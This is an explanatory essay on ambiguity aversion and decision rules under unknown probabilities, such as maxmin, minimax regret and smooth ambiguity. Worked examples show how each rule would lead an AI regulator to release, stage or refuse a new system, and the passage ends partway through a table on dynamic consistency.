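# Ambiguity aversion and the regulation of AI risks that lack agreed probabilities

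## Risk, ambiguity and the regulator's choice

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Someone with this preference would rather bet on a fair coin toss than on a tennis match between two players they know nothing about, at the same stakes and no matter which player the bet backs. The modern form of the idea comes from a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg, and economists have since studied it extensively in theory and experiments. It matters for the regulation of artificial intelligence because regulators have to make decisions about systems whose worst possible effects have no agreed probability. Regulators who dislike unknown odds may write stricter rules than their own best estimates of the harm would call for. Whether that is an error or good sense has long been disputed.

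### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

If a hospital has tested an image-reading AI system on a hundred thousand old scans whose true diagnoses are known, it knows roughly how often the system misses a tumour. It can expect a similar rate next year as long as the patients and scanners stay much the same. This kind of uncertainty, in which people know the probabilities of the outcomes, is called risk.

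People can describe a horrific harm that AI might produce within the next fifty years, but nobody has a probability for it that others must accept. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks whether the right figure is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing. This is an example of ambiguity, in which people can list the outcomes but do not know, or cannot agree on, a single probability for each. Sunstein and many others call it "Knightian uncertainty".

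Ignorance is worse still, because people cannot even list all the possible outcomes. A regulator who tries to write down in advance everything that could go wrong once millions of AI agents bargain with one another will miss some outcomes, and so cannot assign them probabilities.

The boundaries between risk, ambiguity and ignorance are not sharp. Sunstein speaks of "bounded" uncertainty when people know only that a probability lies within some range. A range from 1.99% to 2% is very nearly risk, while a range from 1% to 99% is close to ignorance. Research can also turn ignorance into ambiguity and ambiguity into risk, which is one reason for regulators to wait, though waiting has disadvantages too.

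The term "Knightian" comes from the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) described several ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six, and an insurer can count past fires. A manufacturer about to enlarge a factory has to estimate, because there are too few similar decisions to tabulate. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. According to Machina and Siniscalchi's (2013) survey, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Knight thought that people facing uncertainty lack objective probabilities but form estimates anyway and act on them. Later writers often misread him as saying that such people hold no probabilities at all.

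John Maynard Keynes departed further from ordinary probability in the same year. In his theory, some degrees of belief have no number, and for some pairs of them nobody can say which is greater. Machina and Siniscalchi regard it as the earliest formal account of beliefs that are not numerical probabilities. In his treatise, now part of *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, he also wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to the "weight" of the argument. Someone who has watched ten thousand tosses of a coin and someone judging a coin that nobody has ever tossed may both put the probability of heads at one half, but the first judgment has more weight.

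*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes ambiguity as a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". On this account, ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts or informed people disagree. Unanimity matters a good deal for AI because expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely.

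### Subjective expected utility and the sure-thing principle

The standard theory of rational choice does not distinguish ambiguity from risk. In subjective expected utility theory, a person acts as if they assign one probability to each possible state of the world and one utility, a number for how good or bad it is, to each outcome. They average the utilities of each option's outcomes, weighted by probability, and choose the option with the highest average. Suppose a city council thinks a new AI system for its traffic lights has an 80% chance of working, with a utility of 10, and a 20% chance of causing traffic jams, with a utility of −20. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Leaving the lights alone has a utility of 0, so the council buys the system.

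The council's 80% does not have to come from records of past installations. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in 1954 proposed inferring such probabilities from people's choices. For example, a person who would rather stake a $100 prize on rain than on sunshine must think rain is more likely. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they were maximizing average utility with a single set of probabilities, and so treats every ambiguity as a risk.

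The sure-thing principle, an important axiom, holds that when two options give the same result in some state of the world, that result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a ministry is choosing between a fast audit and a thorough audit of a chatbot. If the maker withdraws the chatbot, the ministry pays the same cancellation fee under either audit. The ministry should then compare the audits by what happens if the chatbot stays on the market, and changing the fee equally for both should not change its ranking. If the ministry would choose the thorough audit knowing the chatbot would stay, and would be indifferent between the audits knowing it would be withdrawn, then not knowing which will happen gives it no reason to choose the fast audit.

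### Ellsberg's two problems

Ellsberg put a pair of imaginary gambles to his colleagues. One uses two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. The balanced urn holds exactly 50 of each colour. The mystery urn holds an unknown mixture, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. The player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random matches it.

Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But most prefer the balanced urn to the mystery urn for a bet on red, and also for a bet on black. Let *p* be the probability that a player who makes both choices gives to red in the mystery urn. Choosing the balanced urn for red means that *p* < ½. Black in the mystery urn has probability 1 − *p*, so choosing the balanced urn for black means that 1 − *p* < ½, or *p* > ½, which contradicts the first inequality.

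The three-colour problem uses only one urn and tests the sure-thing principle directly. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. The player chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
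|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Suppose the player assigns the colours probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*. The first preference implies *r* > *b*. The second implies *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > *r*, so again no probabilities fit both answers. The size of the prize makes no difference, since every bet pays either the prize or nothing.

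The two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, so by the sure-thing principle yellow should not affect the choice. A player who picks red over black should also pick "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". People don't, because each time they choose the bet with a known number of winning balls. They pick red in the first pair because it wins on exactly 30 balls, while black wins on anything from 0 to 60. They pick "black or yellow" in the second because it wins on exactly 60 balls, while "red or yellow" wins on anything from 30 to 90.

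A natural reply is that people who know nothing about the split should treat it as even. People who do this are ambiguity neutral and never run into the contradiction. Knight thought that a man who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. But this rule can produce inconsistent probabilities, a problem Machina and Siniscalchi trace to Keynes. With no information about the colour of a book, "red" and "not red" each get a probability of a half. By the same reasoning "black" and "blue" also get a half each, so the probabilities of the three colours add up to more than one.

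Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, from hypothetical questions, so they are a poor guide to how common the pattern is. Many people still preferred to bet on red from the urn with known odds when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, so they would give up a little of their chance of winning to know the odds. They were only somewhat less reluctant to bet on the mystery urn after seeing a sample of two balls from it, one red and one black. A small minority preferred the unknown odds for both colours. Savage himself gave answers that broke the sure-thing principle when Ellsberg tried the problems on him, and he wanted to keep those answers.

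### What ambiguity aversion is not

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with known odds and the same average payoff. Someone who takes $50 over a bet on the balanced urn is risk averse. Risk aversion does not explain a preference between the two urns, because every bet on either urn pays $100 or nothing. A person who likes gambling at known odds may still avoid the urn with unknown odds.

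A gloomy view of the odds does not explain the usual pattern either. A player who believes that the mystery urn is short of red will avoid it when betting on red, but should choose it when betting on black. Ellsberg called the attitude he had found "conservatism, not pessimism". His typical player does not expect the worst, but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than the player's best estimate. Ellsberg granted that his formula would also describe a player convinced that the urn will turn out badly for whichever colour they bet on. Both players would make the same choices, so an observer has to ask what they believe to tell them apart.

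Concern about very large losses is also distinct from ambiguity aversion. People show ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's problems, where the worst outcome is missing out on $100. Conversely, a person may refuse a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin even when the odds are known, because ruin is so bad. Subjective expected utility theory can explain that refusal by assigning ruin a very large negative utility.

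### The regulator's problem

Suppose a company asks to release a new AI system. The regulator can permit the release, refuse it, or permit it within limits, for instance in a regulatory sandbox, where the company may test or deploy the system under conditions the regulator sets. The benefits are fairly visible, because earlier versions already save users time and money, but the worst possible harms have no track record. Nobody can calculate how often they occur, because the first release of its kind, like the decision of Knight's manufacturer, has no similar cases to count. Sunstein adds that the parts of a complex system may interact in ways nobody can know beforehand, which makes predictions highly unreliable.

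Missing probabilities do not always matter. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, but nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. A ban would be a mistake, since even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. The choice is difficult in cases like another of his, where the benefits are $900 million and nobody can attach probabilities to a wide range of exceptionally serious harms.

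Ellsberg's reasoning suggests that in such cases a conservative decision-maker will lean towards the status quo, because the odds of a familiar course look better known than those of an innovation. An AI regulator who reasoned this way would usually refuse a system or limit it tightly, but ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour restriction. Ellsberg remarked that confidence in familiar ways may be self-deceptive, and Sunstein warns that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. A regulator could permit an AI system for drug discovery because of ambiguity aversion, if they saw the next pandemic as the bigger unknown and AI drug discovery as the best protection against it.

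A strict rule is equally poor evidence that the regulator who wrote it is averse to ambiguity. Ellsberg noted that choices depend on what people expect as well as what they want, and a single choice rarely lets us tell the two apart. Suppose a system brings benefits worth 10 units whether or not it causes a disaster, and a disaster would do 400 units of harm. A regulator who puts the chance of disaster at 1%, trusts that figure and decides by expected value will permit the system, since 10 − 0.01 × 400 = 6, but four other regulators refuse it.

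| Regulator | Chance of disaster | Cost put on the disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks disaster likelier | 5% | 400 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Values what would be lost more highly | 1% | 2,000 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Dislikes gambles, even at known odds | 1% | 400, but counts as 1,500 in a gamble | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Distrusts the estimate | 1%, but cannot rule out 5% | 400 | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−10) = −2 |

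Only the regulator who distrusts the estimate is averse to ambiguity. This regulator gives half the weight to the best estimate and half to the worst estimate that still seems reasonable. Theorists have proposed several formal rules for such cases, and this is one of them. A real regulator may have more than one of these motives.

The refusals look identical to an outsider. Ellsberg could identify ambiguity aversion in his players because he had two choices from each of them, and a second choice from each regulator would help here too. Suppose new research removed all doubt about every regulator's best estimate but left the estimate itself unchanged. In Keynes's terms, the weight would rise and the probability would stay the same. The regulator who thinks disaster likelier would still refuse at 5%, and the ones who value the loss more highly or dislike gambles would still refuse at 1%. The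 regulator who had distrusted the estimate would now permit the system. An outsider can attempt that comparison only where regulators have recorded both their best estimate and how far they trust it.

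## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

Ellsberg proposed a rule like the one followed by the regulator who distrusted the 1% estimate. Economists and statisticians have since developed many others for people who have several probabilities and no agreed way to choose among them. People who accept the same evidence and hold the same values can still reach different answers if they use different rules.

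### One decision, two experts

Suppose the regulator can permit a full release of a new AI system, permit a staged release to a limited number of users, or refuse. A full release brings 20 units of utility if no catastrophe follows and −1,500 if one does. A staged release brings 10 or −600. Refusal brings 0 either way, assuming that keeping the system off the market has no uncertain effects. One expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 2%, for both kinds of release.

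Each expert's estimate is a probability model, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The set of priors contains the models that a decision-maker is unwilling to rule out. On the first expert's figure, the expected value of a full release is 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × (−1,500) = 18.48, and the other expected values are calculated the same way.

| Option | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 2% |
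|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | −1,500 | 18.48 | −10.40 |
| Staged release | 10 | −600 | 9.39 | −2.20 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who follows subjective expected utility must choose one probability. Weighting the experts equally gives a 1.05% chance of catastrophe. At that probability, release is worth 4.04 and staging 3.60, so the regulator releases. A slightly higher probability would change the decision, since staging becomes the better choice above 1.10% and refusal above 1.64%.

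In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) object that having no idea which hypothesis holds is very different from believing that both are equally likely. In their example, a delivery robot carrying cupcakes has fallen down the stairs and broken either one cake or ten. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the best action is to open the container and check. If the chance of ten broken cakes is 51%, it is best to go back for new ones, and if the chance of one broken cake is 51%, it is best to carry on. The best action changes with these small differences in probability, even though nobody has grounds for preferring one figure to another.

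### Unanimity and the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed ranking one option above another only when all the models agree. Write *u* for utility, E*ₚ* for the average under a model *p*, and *C* for the set of priors. Then option *f* is at least as good as option *g* if

E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ≥ E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every *p* in *C*.

This gives up completeness, the axiom that a person can always compare two options. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2020) sets out the axioms, which otherwise match those of expected utility. They include independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under independence, a person who prefers *f* to *g* should also prefer a lottery between *f* and a third option *h* to a lottery between *g* and *h* with the same odds.

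In the example, the unanimity rule cannot rank any of the three options above another, because the two experts' figures lead to opposite rankings. Release is best, staging second and refusal last on the first expert's figure, and the order is reversed on the second's. The rule can still eliminate bad options. A badly designed staged release that yielded 8 or −700 would be worse than the original staged release on both figures, so no regulator should choose it.

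Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every model. When the models disagree about whether allowing an AI system is better than keeping it off the market, a regulator following this rule refuses the system if it has never been on sale but leaves it on the market if the company released it last year. Two regulators with the same evidence and the same values can therefore reach opposite decisions because one of them started later. The status quo may also be unclear. When a company updates a popular chatbot every two months, the status quo could be the present version or the practice of updating it.

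### Worst cases and best cases

A regulator who has to decide, and who doesn't want to lean on the status quo, needs some way of completing the ranking. One is to judge each option by its expected utility under the least favourable model:

*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

This is maxmin expected utility. Release scores −10.40, staging −2.20 and refusal 0, so the regulator refuses.

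The statistician Abraham Wald had recommended a similar rule for statistical decisions. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maxmin rule from axioms about preferences, with Ellsberg's urns in mind. On their account, a player who knows too little about the mystery urn to form one probability considers several. If the player thinks the chance of red could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either red or black has a worst-case chance of 30%. The balanced urn offers 50% on either colour, so the player prefers it whichever colour the bet is on.

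Most of the axioms, such as completeness, transitivity and continuity, are standard. The two distinctive ones concern hedging. Suppose a player holds a bet on red from the mystery urn and agrees to let a fair coin decide whether to swap it for a bet on black. The player now has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, so mixing the two bets has removed the ambiguity. The full independence axiom would rule out a preference for such hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome, which provide no hedge, and call this certainty-independence. The other axiom, uncertainty aversion, holds that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. They proved that people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms choose as if by maxmin with some set of priors, and that only one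 such set fits their preferences. The set must include every probability between any two that it contains. This requirement doesn't affect the example, because the worst case is always at 0.1% or 2%.

The rule's decision depends only on the worst case. Even if release were worth 18,000 instead of 18.48 using the first expert's figure, the regulator would still refuse it as long as its value was negative using the second expert's figure.

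A softer rule, which Frick and colleagues trace to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, mixes the worst case with the best:

*V*(*f*) = *α* × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − *α*) × (highest expected utility).

Economists call this rule alpha-maxmin. It reduces to maxmin when *α* is 1, and it allows for people who sometimes seek ambiguity and sometimes avoid it. In the example, release scores 18.48 − 28.88*α* and staging scores 9.39 − 11.59*α*. The regulator releases the system when *α* is below about 0.53, stages the release when *α* is between about 0.53 and 0.81, and refuses release when *α* is higher.

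These choices don't show that the regulator is averse to ambiguity. A catastrophe is the bad outcome for both kinds of release, so a regulator with an *α* of 0.6 acts like one who believes that the probability of catastrophe is 1.24%. The two regulators would differ only over an option that pays off in a catastrophe, such as an insurance policy, because the lower probability of catastrophe is the worst case for that option.

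The parameter *α* is also hard to interpret. Suppose one regulator puts the chance of a catastrophe between 0.5% and 1.1% and looks only at the worst case, while another puts it between 0.2% and 1.4% and gives the worst case three-quarters of the weight. For any option that a catastrophe would spoil, both act as if the chance were 1.1%, since 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.1. For any option that would pay off in a catastrophe, both act as if it were 0.5%. They make the same choices among such options, so an observer cannot tell whether a regulator sees little ambiguity and is very averse to it, or sees more and is less averse. Frick and colleagues worked out exactly which combinations of weight and set lead to the same choices. They also showed that two such people can start to disagree once each updates their own set in response to news.

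The axioms behind alpha-maxmin came late. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) showed that, with finitely many possible states, an earlier set of axioms permits only the extremes of pure worst case and pure best case. Hartmann (2021) found axioms that cover every weight except one half. Frick and colleagues instead ask people which comparisons they find uncontroversial, and use Bewley's unanimity rule to recover the set of priors from the answers. With that set fixed, they infer *α* from the choices people make when forced to choose.

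### Regret

Savage thought Wald's rule too pessimistic. As Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount, he proposed an alternative in a 1951 review of Wald's book. The regret of an option under a model is its shortfall from the best option available under that model. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

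*R*(*f*) = the maximum, over all *p* in *C*, of (the highest E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] among the options *g*) − E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

| Option | Regret if 0.1% is right | Regret if 2% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10.40 | 10.40 |
| Staged release | 9.09 | 2.20 | 9.09 |
| Refusal | 18.48 | 0 | 18.48 |

The regulator stages the release. Refusal is the worst choice because this rule counts forgone benefits as errors, just as it does harms. But a small change in the second expert's estimate, from 2% to 1.9%, would have made the largest regret from release 8.88, and the regulator would have released without staging.

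The economist Charles Manski has long recommended minimax regret for public policy, including climate policy, where several models fit the evidence and nobody can show which is best. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he also considers planners who can split a population between two treatments. If release and refusal were the regulator's only options, his formula would give the system to 64% of users and withhold it from the rest, reducing the largest regret to 6.65. This split works if harm is proportional to the number of users, as with the side effects of a medicine, but fails if 64% of users can set off the same catastrophe as all of them.

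Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the company adds a reckless option, release without any monitoring, which pays 27 or −2,300. Its expected value is 24.67 at 0.1% and −19.54 at 2%. Staging now falls short of the best option by 15.28 if the first expert is right, while the largest regret from ordinary release is still 10.40. The regulator therefore switches from staging to ordinary release because of an option it does not choose. A company that understood this could add such options to its application to influence the decision.

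The benchmark used to measure regret also matters, and two versions of minimax regret use different ones. The table compares each option with what the regulator would have done on learning which expert was right. Halpern and Leung compare it with what a person would have done on learning how things turned out. By that standard, release has a regret of 1,500 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, while refusal has a regret of 0 if it happens and 20 if it doesn't. The largest expected regret across the experts' probabilities is then 30 for release, 21.80 for staging and 19.98 for refusal, so the regulator refuses.

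### Weighing the models

Rules that look only at extremes ignore how plausible each model is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give each model *p* a weight *μ*(*p*) and then score an option by

*V*(*f*) = the sum, over all *p*, of *μ*(*p*) × *φ*(E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]).

The regulator first calculates the option's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function *φ* to each result, and then averages. If *φ* is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If *φ* is concave, meaning it flattens out as its input grows, a bad result under one model lowers the average more than an equally large good result under another model raises it, so the regulator dislikes options whose expected utility varies between models.

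A convenient choice is *φ*(*x*) = −exp(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. With equal weights and *a* = 0.02, release is as good as a guaranteed value of 1.98 and staging is as good as a guaranteed 3.26, so the regulator stages. The regulator switches from release to staging near *a* = 0.005 and from staging to refusal near *a* = 0.30. As *a* grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin over the models with positive weight.

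Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people maximize expected utility both when they bet at known odds and when they bet on which model is right. They also assume that a person values an option as if it were a bet on the models that pays, under each model, the sure amount the option would be worth to that person if that model were right. The function *φ* is concave when the person is more cautious in bets on the models than in bets at known odds. For instance, someone may guess that there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but be more wary of betting on that expert than of entering a lottery with a 20% chance of winning.

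They say the model's great advantage is that it separates belief from attitude. The weights *μ* describe what the person believes and *φ* describes how much ambiguity bothers them, so an economist could change one and hold the other fixed. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, disputes this with a thought experiment in which a ball drawn from a second urn determines the mixture of colours in the first, and people know even less about the second urn. Aversion to ambiguity seems natural when betting on either urn, but the smooth model allows it only for the first. It treats bets on the second as bets on which probability model is right, and it assumes people hold definite odds on that. A regulator who followed the smooth model would likewise have to hold definite odds on which expert was right.

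In a variation on this experiment, the second urn holds 90 balls, 30 labeled *r* and 60 labeled *b* or *g* in unknown proportion. A player then learns that at least 20 balls are labeled *b* and at least 20 are labeled *g*. This makes the bets less ambiguous, but *b* and *g* remain equally likely, so the weights don't change. To explain why the player now values the bets more, the model would have to change *φ*, even though *φ* was supposed to describe only the player.

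Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that the model handles Epstein's thought experiments naturally and that the experiments pose no paradox. The dispute matters in practice because some economists estimate *φ* from bets on urns and then apply it to financial markets. If Epstein is right, they cannot assume that *φ* carries over, and nobody could use a laboratory estimate of *a* to decide on an AI system.

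### Penalties for distance from a model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a different approach, drawing on the engineering of control systems. They start from a single reference model *q* that the decision-maker finds useful but does not fully trust. The decision-maker considers how an option would do under every other model *p*, and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between *p* and *q*:

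*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p*, of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *λR*(*p*‖*q*).

Here *R* is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a catastrophe with probability *q* in the reference model and *p* in the alternative, it equals *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). The smaller *λ* is, the more the decision-maker takes into account models that are far from the reference model and predict worse outcomes.

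If the regulator takes the first expert's 0.1% as the reference and sets *λ* at 300, release scores −23.9 and staging 8.0, so the regulator stages. The score for release reaches its minimum at a 13.7% chance of catastrophe, and the score for staging at only 0.76%, because the larger loss under release outweighs a larger penalty for moving away from the reference. The regulator releases when *λ* is above about 470, stages when it is between about 140 and 470, and refuses when it is lower. An adviser who trusted only the optimistic first expert could therefore still recommend refusal if *λ* were low enough.

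Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini showed in 2006 that this rule and maxmin belong to one family, in which any suitable penalty *c*(*p*) can replace *λR*(*p*‖*q*). Maxmin sets the penalty at zero inside the set of priors and at infinity outside it. To allow intermediate penalties, they weakened certainty-independence so that the size of the stakes can affect a choice. With *λ* at 100, the regulator in the example refuses the system but would release it if every benefit and harm were a tenth as large. Under maxmin, scaling down all the stakes by the same factor never changes the decision.

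The main difficulty is choosing *λ*, which has no natural value. Another is that the score simplifies to −*λ* ln E*_q*[exp(−*u*(*f*)/*λ*)], which also describes someone who trusts the reference model completely and strongly dislikes gambles. Only choices at known odds could distinguish that person from someone who fears that the model is wrong.

### When every model may be wrong

In most of these rules the decision-maker assumes that one of the models under consideration is right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. They distinguish the "structured" models that people have scientific reasons to take seriously from "unstructured" ones, which have no theory behind them and serve only to test how badly things could go if the structured models were off. With *Q* for the set of structured models, the score becomes

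*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p*, of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + (the smallest penalty *c*(*p*, *q*) for any *q* in *Q*).

If the penalty is relative entropy, this means applying Hansen and Sargent's rule to each expert's model and keeping the lowest score. The extra caution does not change the decision in the example, because the second expert's figure already leads to refusal.

It does matter when the experts agree on what to do. Suppose the second expert had said 1%. Release would then be worth 4.80 and staging 3.90, so release would be best according to both experts. The regulator would choose release under expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin, minimax regret, the smooth model and the unanimity rule. But under the new rule with *λ* at 1,000, release scores −15.1 and staging 1.6, so the regulator chooses staging, and below a *λ* of about 650 the regulator refuses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues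 define a person as neutral towards misspecification if they always prefer whichever of two options is better under every model, and prove that within their framework such a person must be using maxmin. With penalties like relative entropy, people who are not neutral are still willing to bet on whichever of two events is more likely under every model.

Overriding experts who agree is reasonable if they could share a mistake. For instance, both might have studied only earlier systems that lacked some dangerous ability. The difficulty is again that the weight given to a mistake nobody has identified depends on *λ*. The rule also offers no protection against events to which every structured model assigns zero probability, because relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on any model that gives them a positive probability.

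### Who chooses the set of priors

The next table gives the scores based on the original two experts' estimates, and then the regulator's choice after a third expert adds an estimate of 5% or 0.01%. Equal weights and the smooth model give each expert the same weight. Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option with the lowest score.

| Rule | Release | Staging | Refusal | Choice | With 5% added | With 0.01% added |
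|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.04 | 3.60 | 0 | Release | Refuse | Release |
| Unanimity with inertia | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking | Status quo | Status quo | Status quo |
| Maxmin | −10.40 | −2.20 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Alpha-maxmin, *α* = 0.6 | 1.15 | 2.44 | 0 | Stage | Refuse | Stage |
| Minimax regret, model by model | 10.40 | 9.09 | 18.48 | Stage | Refuse | Stage |
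| Smooth model, *a* = 0.02 | 1.98 | 3.26 | 0 | Stage | Refuse | Release |
| Penalty from 0.1%, *λ* = 300 | −23.9 | 8.0 | 0 | Stage | Stage | Stage |
| Misspecification, *λ* = 1,000 | −49.0 | −6.7 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Widening the set upwards has much more effect than widening it downwards, because the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. Under maxmin, the regulator refuses release if any figure in the set is above 1.64%, however many lower figures it contains. Under minimax regret, with the first expert's figure as the lowest, the regulator refuses if any figure is above about 4.7%. Under the penalty rule, new experts have no effect unless the regulator changes the reference model. With equal weights or the smooth model, the number of experts on each side also matters. If a hundred more experts agreed with the first one, a regulator who weighted everyone equally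 would be far more inclined to release, while one who used maxmin would make the same decision as before.

The choice of whose estimates to include can therefore determine the outcome, but the formal theory barely addresses it. Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set of probabilities from a person's choices, so it need not match the estimates they have heard. A regulator who acts on a range of 0.1% to 2% may have read a forecast of 10% and dismissed it. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that one person's set may be larger than another's because of different information, a stronger dislike of ambiguity, or both.

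Manski proposes that society decide what counts as a good outcome and that researchers decide which possibilities are credible. Under maxmin, this would give researchers something close to a veto over the AI system, since they would decide whether 2% belongs in the set of credible probabilities. Researchers may make such choices loosely. In climate science, according to Manski, model comparisons have usually included whichever models their makers chose to enter, because scientists have no agreed test for leaving any out.

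Dominitz and Manski warn against making the set so small that it claims knowledge people don't have, or so large that it discards knowledge they do have. Assumptions can narrow the set, but Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less believable. The decision can also depend on how experts' views are combined. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0.1% to 1.5% and another gives 1% to 2%. A regulator who keeps every figure that either expert allows has a range of 0.1% to 2%, and under maxmin refuses. If both ranges are sound and concern the same probability, that probability must lie where they overlap, between 1% and 1.5%. At 1.5%, staging is worth 0.85 and release −2.80, so the regulator would then stage.

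Evidence can also narrow the set, but the usual method of updating sometimes prevents this. It revises each model separately and discards only those that gave the evidence zero probability. Two experts who were certain of their estimates of 0.1% and 2% would therefore keep them after a thousand safe releases, and a regulator using maxmin would still refuse.

Halpern and Leung's remedy is to give each model a weight, lower it when the model predicts the evidence less well than its rivals, and multiply the model's expected regret by its weight. The regulator in the example, using their outcome-by-outcome version of regret, would start by refusing release, move to staging after 5 safe releases of similar systems, and move to full release after 55. A regulator who refuses every system would have to get this evidence from other countries. Halpern and Leung add that the method is suitable only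 when the underlying probability stays the same across observations, which is doubtful when each new AI system is more capable than the last.

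## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Ambiguity aversion may describe how people choose even if it isn't how they ought to choose. Savage stood by his answers to Ellsberg's problems even though they violated his own sure-thing principle, which suggests that people can remain averse to ambiguity after careful thought. Critics reply that he considered only one choice at a time, and that ambiguity aversion leads to absurd results when people make a series of choices.

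Both sides mostly accept the same test of rationality. A choice is rational for people who would not regret it after seeing it fully analyzed, without learning any new facts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) take this test from a book by Gilboa and Schmeidler in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, the draft that became *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). People who judge an event less likely than one part of it fail the test, because they are usually embarrassed once somebody explains the mistake.

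### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised an early objection in a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article. A player who lets a fair coin choose between red and black has an even chance of winning, whatever the mix of colors in the mystery urn, so Raiffa saw no reason to pay more for the balanced urn.

Raiffa also applied the coin to the three-colour problem. In one package, heads gives a bet on red and tails a bet on "black or yellow", which are the bets most people prefer. In a second package, heads gives a bet on black and tails a bet on "red or yellow", which are the bets most people reject. In both packages every colour wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn. Yet it seems that a player who prefers each bet in the first package should also prefer that package to the second.

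A maxmin player who can choose a colour by flipping a coin is indifferent between the two urns, as Raiffa wanted, but it doesn't follow that a player who has to name a colour should be indifferent too. In the three-colour case, inferring a preference for the whole package from a preference for each part requires the independence axiom, which ambiguity-averse people reject when the package is a hedge, as it is here.

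Tossing a coin to choose between release and refusal would not help the regulator. The toss has half the expected value of release, which is 9.24 on the first expert's figure and −5.20 on the second's, so refusal is still the maxmin choice. A hedge needs an option that does well when catastrophe is likely, and refusal is worth 0 whichever expert is right.

The coin toss also has a weakness, because once the coin lands on heads, the player holds an ordinary bet on red at unknown odds and would like to toss again. The hedge only works for people who evaluate the whole gamble before the toss and then abide by the result.

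### Plans that fall apart

In most of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, the difficulty is sticking to an earlier plan. Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. An experimenter draws a ball and looks at it. If it is yellow, the player wins $100. If it is not, the experimenter says so, and the player bets on red or black for the same prize. A plan to bet on black is therefore equivalent to a bet on "black or yellow", and a plan to bet on red is equivalent to a bet on "red or yellow". The player uses maxmin and considers every mixture of black and yellow possible.

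| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Worst-case value before the draw | Worst-case value after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
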